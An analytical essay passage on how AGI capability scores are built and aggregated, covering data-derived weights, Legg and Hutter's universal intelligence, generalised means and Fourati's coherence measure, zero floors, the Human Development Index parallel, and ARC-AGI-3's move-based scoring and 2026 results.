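The loadings shift more when the set of tests changes. HumanEval's loading fell from 0.45 to 0.20 in an analysis that added a harder knowledge test, MMLU-Pro. Krakauer links the fall to models using tools such as code interpreters for procedural work. But only nine models had results on all six benchmarks, so the models had changed as well as the tests. If an AGI score used such loadings, programming could lose more than half its weight because of which results were available. The score's builder could avoid this by freezing the weights, but the weights might then describe models that nobody uses any more.

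### What varies together and what matters

Factor analysis would give long-term memory storage no weight if every system in the sample scored zero on it, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, because scores that are all the same can't correlate with scores on other tests. Yet many people would call the ability to remember new experiences essential to general intelligence. Conversely, a minor skill such as formatting references could get a high loading if the models that did it well also did well at everything else.

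The main objection to using weights derived from data for an AGI score is that they reflect how results vary in a sample chosen by a researcher. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They add that splitting a benchmark in two, like splitting a domain, would roughly double its weight. Epoch publishes a separate index for cybersecurity, and many of its benchmarks don't count towards the general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

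The choice of models matters too. Highly specialised systems can get low ECI scores even if they excel in their own field. Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' equation predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second component that he named "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A sample with more or fewer Claude models could change how much each benchmark contributes.

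Defenders can reply that the index is meant for measurement and prediction. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test and says individual values are meaningless except in comparison with others. On this view, the index should be judged by whether it predicts results that matter to people, and some evidence suggests that it does. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in the actual results. Their capability estimates also accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

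Predicting performance on real work is harder. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores. Those two roughly tie on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra's average grade on the tasks was 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2's. An employer choosing between them would have learned little from the ECI. The result doesn't refute the index, since the tasks came from one organisation, but it shows that models with similar scores can differ considerably at real work.

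Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues more broadly for borrowing such methods from psychology, on the grounds that average accuracy reveals little about why a model succeeds or where it will fail. These methods can separate a model's ability from the difficulty of its tests, but they can't make up for a missing test of memory.

A more ambitious reply is that the particular tests stop mattering once there are enough of them. Chojecki (2025), in *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space*, gives a mathematical version. He treats every possible set of tests as a point in a space, with similar sets close together, and assumes that a system's score cannot change abruptly between neighbours. If the system reaches the AGI threshold on a panel of test sets spread throughout the space, its score on any other set is at least

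threshold − 2Lδ

Here L is the fastest rate at which the score can change with distance, and δ is the greatest distance between any test set and the nearest one in the panel. If L is 1 and δ is 0.05, a system that scores at least 0.80 on every test set in the panel cannot score below 0.70 on any other.

The guarantee is weaker when the tests cover less of the space. A collection of popular benchmarks with no test of long-term memory leaves a large part of the space empty, which makes δ large. Researchers also have to define what makes two sets of tests similar. Chojecki's measure of distance adds up three kinds of difference, and researchers have to choose a weight for each.

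### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid selecting tests by including every task that a computer could run. They call each task an environment. An agent acts in it, receives observations and rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. A game of chess is an environment, and so is a simulated stock market. The agent's universal intelligence is

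sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The score is still a weighted sum, like the simplest AGI scores, but it covers infinitely many environments and a formula sets all the weights.

Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The shrinking weights also avoid an infinite total, which equal weights would produce because there are infinitely many environments.

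No test can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The score is useful as a definition because it doesn't refer to people, school subjects or any existing benchmark. That independence also means that any environment involving English or American history gets almost no weight, because its program must be long enough to contain the language or the history. Most of the score comes from very simple environments in which an AI's skill would have no commercial value.

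### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one line in a language designed for statistics may take a page in another. To define K, a researcher must therefore choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program written in its own code.

Suppose one agent always succeeds in environment A and always fails in B, and another does the opposite. On a machine that needs 2 bits to describe A and 5 to describe B, the first agent gets 0.25 from the pair and the second gets about 0.03. On a machine with the lengths reversed, the second agent scores higher by the same margin.

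A theorem limits how much K can differ between machines. Any program for one machine will run on another if a translator comes first, so K can grow by no more than the length of the translator. An extra 100 bits hardly matter when compressing a file of a million bits, but in Legg and Hutter's sum the shortest programs get most of the weight, and 100 bits change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

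*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can distort the score. A researcher can design a machine on which the shortest program, by a wide margin, is an environment that gives full reward for pressing a particular button and no reward ever again after any other action. Most of the weight then goes to this environment, so an agent that only ever presses that button gets close to the highest possible score.

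Hutter, who helped invent the measure, and Leike proved that for any agent a computer can run, there is a machine on which the agent scores close to the maximum. They also proved that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given machine, can score close to the minimum on a different one. The measure can therefore rank agents only after someone has chosen the machine.

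Researchers could agree on a small, standard machine before testing anything, so that nobody could design one to favour a particular agent. Giving ten domains 10% each has the same advantage. But researchers would still need a reason to prefer the chosen machine to another equally simple one, and the formula does not provide it.

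## How far strength in one domain may offset weakness in another

A weighted sum lets a system make up for a missing ability with strength elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead, giving the example of a system with an AGI score of 90% but no long-term memory storage. Such a system must have full marks in the other nine domains, yet they write that a form of "amnesia" would severely limit it. Besides publishing the profile of domain scores, the score's designer can replace the sum with a rule that penalizes uneven profiles more heavily.

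### From the average to the minimum

Most such rules belong to one family, the generalised mean:

M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Each x is a domain score between 0 and 1, n is the number of domains, and p is a setting the builder chooses. Lowering p moves the combined score from the ordinary average towards the lowest domain score. The table applies the family to the earlier example of a system that scores 100% in language and 20% in memory.

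| p | Name | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | 60% |
| 0 | geometric mean | (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 45% |
| −1 | harmonic mean | n / (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ) | 33% |
| towards −∞ | minimum | the smallest x | 20% |

The general formula would divide by zero at p = 0, so mathematicians use the value it approaches there, which is the geometric mean.

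*VAHBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that make long videos, uses the geometric mean because an ordinary average can hide a severe weakness. Results of 1, 0.75 and 0.05 have the same ordinary average as three results of 0.6, but their geometric mean is 0.335, compared with 0.6 for the equal results. The minimum would also separate them, but it ignores every improvement outside the worst area. The geometric mean counts all improvements, and a small gain raises it more where the result is low. In the example above, an extra percentage point in memory raises the score about five times as much as one in language.

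The choice of mean often makes little difference to rankings. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well models handle long texts, combines three scores with a harmonic mean. Switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved none of its 26 models by more than three places. The levels changed much more. A model with 90, 90 and 30 averages 70, but its harmonic mean is 54. (*ATLAS* prints 50.6, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

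Rankings become less stable when some results are close to zero. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 23 reasoning tasks and combined the results with a harmonic mean to reward broadly competent models. DeepSeek R1 has a higher average than Gemini 2.0 Flash on those tasks (35% to 24%) but a lower harmonic mean (6.8% to 9.8%), mainly because it scored zero on two of them. Random guessing would have earned 1.6% on one of those two. The researchers found that models scoring below the guessing level had mostly run out of output space before giving an answer, so a zero there may reflect the length of the output more than the quality of the reasoning.

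No mean in the family can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, and neither can any set of positive weights. The choice of p changes how far each model appears to be from 100%, which is what an AGI score is meant to measure.

### Fourati's coherence measure

Fares Fourati, of the Saudi university KAUST, proposes a stricter score in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He thinks general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate ability in every essential domain, and that a system with no memory or no perception can't be general whatever its average. Instead of choosing one value of p, he averages the generalised mean over all values from −1 to 1:

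coherence score = ½ × (area under the curve of M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1)

A computer calculates the area by evaluating M(p) at evenly spaced points. Fourati stops at −1 because stricter means hardly respond to progress. At the extreme, the minimum stays where it is until the worst domain improves. He calls the geometric mean, in the middle of the range, a "sweet spot". His results for the two OpenAI models are:

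| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| **Average over the whole range** | **7%** | **24%** |

These figures use the first published profile of GPT-5. On the corrected one, with its average of 57%, the coherence score is 23%.

Nearly all of that 23% comes from the upper half of the range, between p = 0 and p = 1. GPT-5's zero in memory storage brings the generalised mean close to zero when p is negative, so the lower half adds less than one point. If Fourati had averaged over only the upper half, he would have reported 45%, about twice as much. A range from −2 to 1 would have given 16%. His reasons for preferring moderate values of p are sensible, but they don't single out −1 as the lower limit, and the choice of limit strongly affects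 the score of any system with a zero in some domain.

The measure works as he intends for the system Hendrycks and colleagues warn about, which has nine perfect results and no memory storage. Its coherence score is 38% instead of 90%. But a system with 40% in everything would rank above it, and one with 25% in all ten domains would rank above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 beats it in nine of them. Someone who needed help with almost any task at a computer would be better off with GPT-5.

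### A floor of one millionth

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero and leaves the harmonic mean undefined, because calculating the harmonic mean requires dividing by each result. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which compares AI models and the software around them, lets any zero reduce its geometric index to zero. Fourati replaces every zero with a small positive floor constant, one millionth, which he describes as small enough not to affect the domain results. That is true of GPT-5's nine nonzero results, but the choice of constant has a large effect on the combined score.

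The table recalculates GPT-5's scores from the corrected profile with four floors.

| Number used in place of zero | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39% | 36% |
| 0.001 | 31% | 28% |
| 0.000001 (Fourati's choice) | 15% | 23% |
| 0.000000001 | 8% | 22% |

With ten domains and one zero, making the floor a thousand times smaller halves the geometric mean, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. The smallest floor in the table is realistic. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI models, replaces zeros with a billionth in its geometric-mean version and describes the effect on other scores as negligible.

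The coherence score changes less than the geometric mean at the bottom of the table. With a floor of one millionth, the lower half of the range already adds almost nothing to the score, so a smaller floor lowers the score only slightly. Raising the floor to 0.01 adds 13 points.

The comparison between the two models is even more sensitive to the floor, because it replaces four zeros in GPT-4's geometric mean. With a floor of 0.01, GPT-5's geometric mean is about four times GPT-4's. With a floor of one millionth, it is 66 times as high.

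Fourati suggests reading the floor as the lowest ability that a test can detect. By that standard, one millionth is far too small, because Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, which makes 10% the smallest result above zero in any domain. A floor of half that step, 5%, would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of 45%. A zero in their scoring also means only that a model missed a pass mark, and it may still have some ability. They write that current models score "near 0%" on storage and lack "appreciable" ability there, which does not rule out a small amount. Recording a true 3% as 0% barely changes an ordinary average, but it sharply lowers a geometric mean with a floor of one millionth.

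The same difficulty affects Fourati's claim that even 24% is an upper bound, which he bases on applying geometric means inside the domains as well. GPT-5's reasoning result then falls from 70% to 19%, hearing from 60% to 1.4% and speed from 30% to 0.01%. Most of the fall in reasoning comes from adaptation, a single one-point test that GPT-5 failed. With a floor of 0.01, the reasoning result would be 48%. GPT-5 scored zero on seven of the ten speed tests, mostly for slow responses to images and sounds, and it is hard to see why these zeros should outweigh perfect results for reading, writing and arithmetic.

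### What one point of memory is worth

To show how much the weakest domain matters, Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in memory storage, which rises from 0% to 30%. The next table includes that case and a smaller improvement, from zero points to one.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (floor of one millionth) | 57% | 15% | 0% | 23% |
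| 10% | 58% | 49% | 37% | 48% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 49% | 54% |

Raising one domain's score from 0% to 30% adds three points to the ordinary average and 31 to the coherence score. Fourati takes such jumps as evidence that closing one critical gap can greatly strengthen a whole system. But the jump comes from the formula, and he hasn't measured whether a system with better memory does other things better.

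Most of the gain in the coherence score also comes from the first point earned for storage. If one grader decided that GPT-5 remembered just enough to earn one point for storage and another decided it didn't, their coherence scores would be 48% and 23%, while their ordinary averages would differ by one point.

A geometric mean still allows compensation, but at a different rate, which becomes extreme near zero. Suppose GPT-5 gained one point in storage and its mathematics result fell from 100% to 0.001%. With Fourati's floor, its geometric mean would not change. Its ordinary average would drop from 57% to 48%, which seems to better describe a model that had lost nearly all its mathematical ability.

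A builder who wants to discourage uneven profiles without setting a minimum for any domain can keep p above zero. At p = 0.5, the score is the square of the average square root, so a zero in one domain adds nothing but doesn't make the whole score zero. GPT-5 would get 49%, rising to 54% with one point in storage and 57% with three, but the system without any memory would still get 81%. Fourati rejects this setting because he thinks it exaggerates progress, and anyone who considers memory indispensable will agree. A stated minimum would be a more direct way to require memory than a smaller p.

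### The Human Development Index

The United Nations made a similar change to its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income for each country. For 20 years the index was an ordinary average of the three. *Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (Herrero, Martínez and Villar, 2010) proposed a geometric mean, and the UN adopted one in its report of the same year. The UN made the change because the ordinary average treated the three parts as perfect substitutes, which let a country make up for any loss of health with enough income.

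The economist Martin Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, then calculated how much extra income would keep a country's score under the new formula unchanged if its people lived one year less. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, the answer was 51 cents per person per year, so a policy that raised incomes by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would have raised the country's score. In the richest countries, a year of life was worth about $9,000. The highest valuation was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the ratio of average incomes was only 460 to 1.

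The switch to a geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. It affected Zimbabwe most because the country's income was near the bottom of the scale, where the formula gives each extra dollar a lot of weight. The change was meant to stop income from making up for poor health, but in the poorest places it let a smaller gain in income offset the same loss of health. Ravallion found that the new end points of the scales had not caused this by themselves, but that different end points would have reduced the effect. The end points work much like the floor in Fourati's measure.

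In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, on the site of New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), a member of the UN report's team replied to critics. He or she defended the principle that the less a country has of something, the more it gains from an improvement, and objected to judging a method by whether its results are welcome. The critics' answer, NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), accepts that perfect substitution was a dubious assumption. But with the data held constant, the new mean alone considerably lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

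Each side made a valid point that also applies to AGI scores. GPT-5's low score doesn't count against Fourati's principle. But anyone who builds a score on that principle also sets exchange rates between domains, and should calculate them before publishing. The rates for the AGI profiles are more extreme than Zimbabwe's because the profiles contain zeros.

### The test on 17 benchmarks

Fourati also applies his measure to 17 benchmarks that Google used to compare its Gemini 3 Pro with three other models. The benchmarks cover science, mathematics, programming, images, use of tools and long documents. None of the results is zero, so the floor doesn't affect the scores, and this is a fairer test of the measure. The paper states a coherence score only for Gemini 3 Pro, 67%. The other scores in the table are calculated from the results it lists.

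| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 67% | 61% | 67% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58% | 40% | 11% | 37% | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 42% | 17% | 40% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 36% | 7% | 33% | 4.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads on every mean, and its coherence score is only five points below its average because it has no result under 23%. The coherence score spreads the other three models out a little and reverses the order of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, putting Claude ahead. The reversal comes from ScreenSpot-Pro, which requires finding things on a computer screen. Claude scored 36.2% on it and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5%, a weakness that is useful to know about and that an average would not show.

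Another benchmark, MathArena Apex, shows the risk. Its contest problems are very hard, and the last three models in the table scored between 0.5% and 1.6% on them. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmonic mean would be 30% instead of 7%. Few educated adults could solve such problems either, so a score near zero is weak evidence that a model lacks an ordinary human ability. A difficult test lowers the harmonic mean just as a missing ability does. The harmonic mean needs results on a common scale even more than an arithmetic mean does, and these 17 results are raw percentages.

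A model with no memory storage can score at most 38% on the ten-domain profile, so a score of 67% would also be impossible for it there. None of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model remembers something days later. Fourati accepts that no percentage can express progress towards AGI unless the tests cover all the essential abilities, which is a good reason not to compare 67% with GPT-5's 24%.

### Whether 24% fits the evidence better

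To support the measure, Fourati compares its scores with results on other tests. GPT-5's coherence score is 24%, and its average is 58%. The coherence score is closer to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. For GPT-4, he compares a coherence score of 7% with a score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

The agreement on ARC-AGI-2 is loose. Hendrycks and colleagues graded GPT-5 in its automatic mode, which neither of the two versions quite matches. The plain geometric mean, 16%, falls inside the range from 10% to 18%, but 24% falls outside it, so by this reasoning Fourati should have preferred the geometric mean. His own 17 benchmarks also include ARC-AGI-2, and there the coherence score and the ARC-AGI-2 score are far apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a coherence score of 33% but scores 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude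 Sonnet 4.5 has a higher coherence score than GPT-5.1 but does worse on ARC-AGI-2.

The match for GPT-4 is weaker still. The 6% belongs to GPT-4o, a later model, and is a harmonic mean. Kazemi and colleagues added one percentage point to every result so that zeros wouldn't break the calculation. Adding a tenth of a point instead would have lowered the 6% to 1%. GPT-4o's ordinary average on the same 23 tasks is 23%, close to GPT-4's ordinary AGI score of 27%. The scores here are similar when both are ordinary averages or both penalise imbalance, but that doesn't show which kind of score is right.

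Newer models make the comparison with ARC-AGI-2 hard to sustain. In November 2026, the results table of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzles, lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. If ARC-AGI-2 tracked coherence, both models would need nearly full marks in all ten domains, including memory storage. Nobody has published ten-domain grades for them, so their storage may have improved too. But solving a grid puzzle doesn't require long-term memory, so a model could reach 95% on ARC-AGI-2 with no progress on memory. The resemblance in 2025 reflected how hard the puzzles were for GPT-5 and offers little guidance on how to combine ten domains.

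### Bottlenecks and substitutes

Without that support, the case for a stricter mean depends on whether a weak ability really holds back the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues think it does, and compare an artificial mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. They then add up the scores for the parts, which seems somewhat inconsistent with that comparison. Fourati cites research on people, which finds that limited working memory or slow processing can hold back reasoning and learning, and that strengths tend to go together.

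When weakness in one domain harms performance in another, the second domain's score should already reflect it. If poor memory damaged GPT-5's mathematics, its mathematics score and its average would both be lower. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, so penalising its total again for poor memory assumes damage that the tests didn't find.

Defenders of the engine analogy can answer that the tests are short and measure abilities separately, while a long project needs several abilities at once. A researcher who forgets each day's work will not finish a study, however good they are at mathematics. This is the best argument for multiplying scores, because when every step of a job must succeed, the chance of finishing it is the product of the chances of completing each step once the earlier ones are done. But an evaluator would have to test whole jobs to know how strong the effect is. *DISCERN*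 (2026), which tests AI agents on scientific work, takes a geometric mean over three stages of research and warns that the result is not a probability of completing all three, because agents attempt each stage separately.

The other difficulty is that something outside the model can make up for a missing ability, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles show. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes of its own choosing. With the adapter, which also condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% at a lower effort setting, for $19,000. Better outside support for memory removed almost all of the weakness.

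Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions" and consider them brittle. Their complaint about cost looks weaker after Astra's result, but the puzzles don't test work that requires weeks of accumulated experience. They see a similar limit in internet search, which can correct a model's shaky recall of public facts but can't supply a memory of private conversations. They object more to parts that only imitate learning than to added parts in general, since the remedy they suggest for missing memory storage is itself an add-on module, one that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience.

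How far one ability can replace another therefore depends on the pair and on the task. Notes can replace memory during a puzzle, and search can replace recall in a history quiz, but mathematical ability cannot replace hearing when transcribing a recording. A single value of p does not account for these differences. Under Fourati's measure, a system that was completely deaf but otherwise perfect would get 38%, the same as one that could never learn anything new. Reynolds's weights would give the deaf system a slightly lower geometric mean than the other, because they weight hearing more heavily than storage. Many people would accept that a complete inability to form memories removes more than half of someone's general intelligence, but few would accept that deafness does.

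## Adding speed, cost and efficiency to a capability score

Two systems can give the same correct answers even though one takes a second per question and the other takes a week. They may also differ in price or in how much practice they needed beforehand. Anyone who builds an AGI score has to decide whether to include such differences in the score, report them separately or leave them out.

### Four things called efficiency

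"Efficiency" covers at least four quantities, and theories of intelligence differ on which of them belong to ability. CHC theory counts speed as part of ability. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, cares about how much experience a system needs to learn something new.

| Quantity | Example | Where it counts as ability |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | seconds needed to name a colour | CHC theory and the AGI score built on it |
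| Money or energy per task | dollars spent on each puzzle | usually nowhere, though many evaluators report it |
| Examples needed to learn | sample puzzles seen before finding the rule | Chollet's definition of intelligence |
| Moves needed to finish | key presses used to complete a game | ARC-AGI-3, the newest benchmark in Chollet's series |

A system can do well on one measure of efficiency and badly on others. A chess program might win in very few moves but need millions of training games and an hour of computing before each move.

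Other frameworks leave out most measures of speed, cost and efficiency. DeepMind's researchers measure speed separately from their ten faculties. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence counts only the reward an agent collects. A slow learner loses some reward while it is learning, but the formula does not account for computing time or electricity.

Money is the hardest of the four to defend as part of intelligence, because a model doesn't become less capable when its owner raises the price. The cost still matters to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

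### Speed as a tenth of the score

Hendrycks and colleagues measure speed with ten tests worth one point each. Three cover reading, writing and simple arithmetic. The others cover searching a text or image, comparing items, reacting to one signal, choosing between several responses, spotting subtle differences, judging which of two things is larger, and moving a mouse pointer. One sample task is to copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds, and another is to draw as many circles as possible with the mouse in 20 seconds.

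GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned their three points for reading, writing and arithmetic. On the other seven tasks, GPT-5 was too slow, while GPT-4 couldn't handle the images and sounds that several require.

Without the speed domain, GPT-5 would score 54 out of 90, or 60%, and GPT-4 would score 24 out of 90, which still rounds to 27%. GPT-5's score changes more because both models score 30% on speed, which is well below GPT-5's average in the other domains but only slightly above GPT-4's. The gap between the models would grow from 30 points to 33.

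Scoring speed can also offset gains in other domains. A model that reasons for longer may solve harder puzzles, and GPT-5 had two induction points left to gain. If a slower setting earned both points but made the model fail the arithmetic speed test, its total would rise by one point, to 58%. If the setting also made reading and writing too slow, the total would fall to 56%, even though the model reasoned better.

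In the automatic mode that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, GPT-5 sets its own thinking time. Grading each domain at the setting that suits it best would remove the conflict, but the evaluator should then also check that the system can pick the right setting without help, as a person does when asked an easy question.

Unlike a person's reaction time, a model's depends on the chips it runs on, the distance to the data centre and how many other users it is serving. A developer could gain speed points by renting faster machines without changing the model. This is acceptable if the score describes a complete system, but it makes speed less informative about the model itself.

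Under these weights, a system that takes a year over each answer could still score 82%, which is absurdly high. Scoring zero for speed would bring it down to only 90% if it had full marks in the other nine domains. It would lose another eight points on tests in those domains that also require quick responses: retrieval fluency (six points), spatial scanning (one) and natural conversation (one).

Reynolds pointed out that a slow system can still reason if it has enough time. That is a good reason not to treat slowness as a lack of reasoning, but it doesn't justify giving a practically useless system a score of 82%. A time limit on every test would address this more directly than a separate speed domain, because late answers would also earn nothing in mathematics or reading.

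### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet gives efficiency a much larger role. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* proposed judging a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills, not by how well it performs particular tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's 2026 benchmark paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, extends the idea to AGI, which should be able to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

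The case for including efficiency is that skill at a task can reflect a system's preparation more than its ability to learn. With enough data and computing power, developers can train a system to play Go better than any person, but the same system may be unable to play a game it has never seen. Similarly, if two students get the same grade, one after ten lessons and the other after a thousand, most teachers would expect the first to learn the next subject faster.

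Unlike Chollet, Hendrycks and colleagues do not count preparation against a system. They gave GPT-5 full marks in mathematics regardless of how many textbooks and practice problems its developers had used. That is the right way to grade a system for someone who wants to know what it can do now. Chollet wants to know what it will be able to do with a task that nobody prepared it for.

The first ARC-AGI puzzles, from 2019, tested this by limiting the number of examples. The test-taker saw a few coloured grids, each paired with a transformed version, and had to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No background knowledge beyond basic ideas, such as objects and simple geometry, was supposed to help.

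Even when a test provides only a few examples, a developer can prepare for it by having a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the standard ARC colour codes, with green as 3 and magenta as 6, although its prompt contained neither the codes nor the name of the benchmark. That is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much this helped.

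A complete measure of learning efficiency would count all this earlier practice. Companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to measure it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, instead tries to design tasks so new that earlier practice helps little.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out what the moves do, guess what counts as winning and then carry out a plan. Each game has several levels that build on one another.

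The paper lists time, computation, data and exposure to risk as resources that an intelligent player might save, but it measures only moves. Fewer moves mean less exploration and less chance of a serious mistake, so the number of moves reflects data and risk fairly well. It doesn't reflect computation, because a model can reason for an hour before pressing a key and the benchmark still records one move.

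The human baseline comes from nearly 500 members of the public whom the foundation tested in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game for the first time, and it entered the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of moves among those who completed it. With an even number of players, it uses the slower of the middle two. The score is then

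level score = (baseline moves / system's moves)²

A system that matches a baseline of 10 moves gets 100%. One that takes 20 moves gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A system can score at most 115% on a level, which it reaches with about 7% fewer moves than the baseline.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of one, level 2 a weight of two, and so on. This invented five-level game shows the calculation:

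| Level | Baseline moves | System's moves | Level score | Share of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 2/15 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3/15 |
| 4 | 30 | 45 | 44% | 4/15 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 5/15 |
| **Game score** | | | **37%** | |

The system finished four of the five levels but scores only 37% on the game. It would score 48% if the ratio were not squared, and 67% if there were no penalty for extra moves. The benchmark score is the plain average of all the game scores.

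ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 moves and then got stuck, for a game score of 2.04%. The game has seven levels, so the first is worth 1/28 of the total, and the score implies a baseline of 28 moves. The replay also shows why later levels deserve more weight. Opus acted on the wrong assumption that a click teleported its character. The first level was easy enough to finish anyway, but the mistake stopped it on the second.

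### The reasons for the rules

The formula resembles one from robot navigation that rewards a robot for reaching its destination by a short path. *ARC-AGI-3* defends the squaring because a plain ratio would give 50% for taking twice as many moves as a human, making clearly inferior play look nearly human. Squaring also discourages blind search. In a 2025 preview competition, the two best entries tried as many moves as they could to find a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

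Scoring each level separately stops long levels from dominating a game's score. Level 6 of the game vc33 takes about 50 moves, while level 1 takes fewer than five. If the evaluator added up the moves for the whole game, slight inefficiency on level 6 would obscure performance on level 1.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best player and no level could score more than 100%. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the limit to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the changes. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to match the fastest players. Also, a player who easily beat the baseline on all but one level still couldn't score 100% overall.

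The higher limit lets high scores on some levels make up for a low score on another. In a five-level game, a player with 115% on the first four levels needs 70% on the last for a full score, which allows about 20% more moves than the baseline. Under the old limit, the same player would have got 90%. ARC Prize is therefore slightly wrong to write that 100% means matching the median player on every level. A score of 100% does require finishing every level, because a separate rule prevents bonuses from making up for unfinished levels.

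Testing is expensive, so the foundation also stops a model that uses more than five times the human number of moves on a level. A level finished exactly at that limit would score only 4%. But the cutoff can lower a model's score by more than that, because a model that doesn't finish a level never reaches the later levels, which count for more.

### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark came out, the best model tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. Eight months later, a model scored 100%.

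| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Software around the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | standard |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | not stated |

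The November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. It lists GPT-6's near-perfect score with the adapter and GPT-5.6's 7.8% with the standard software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared the two numbers as if they came from the same test.

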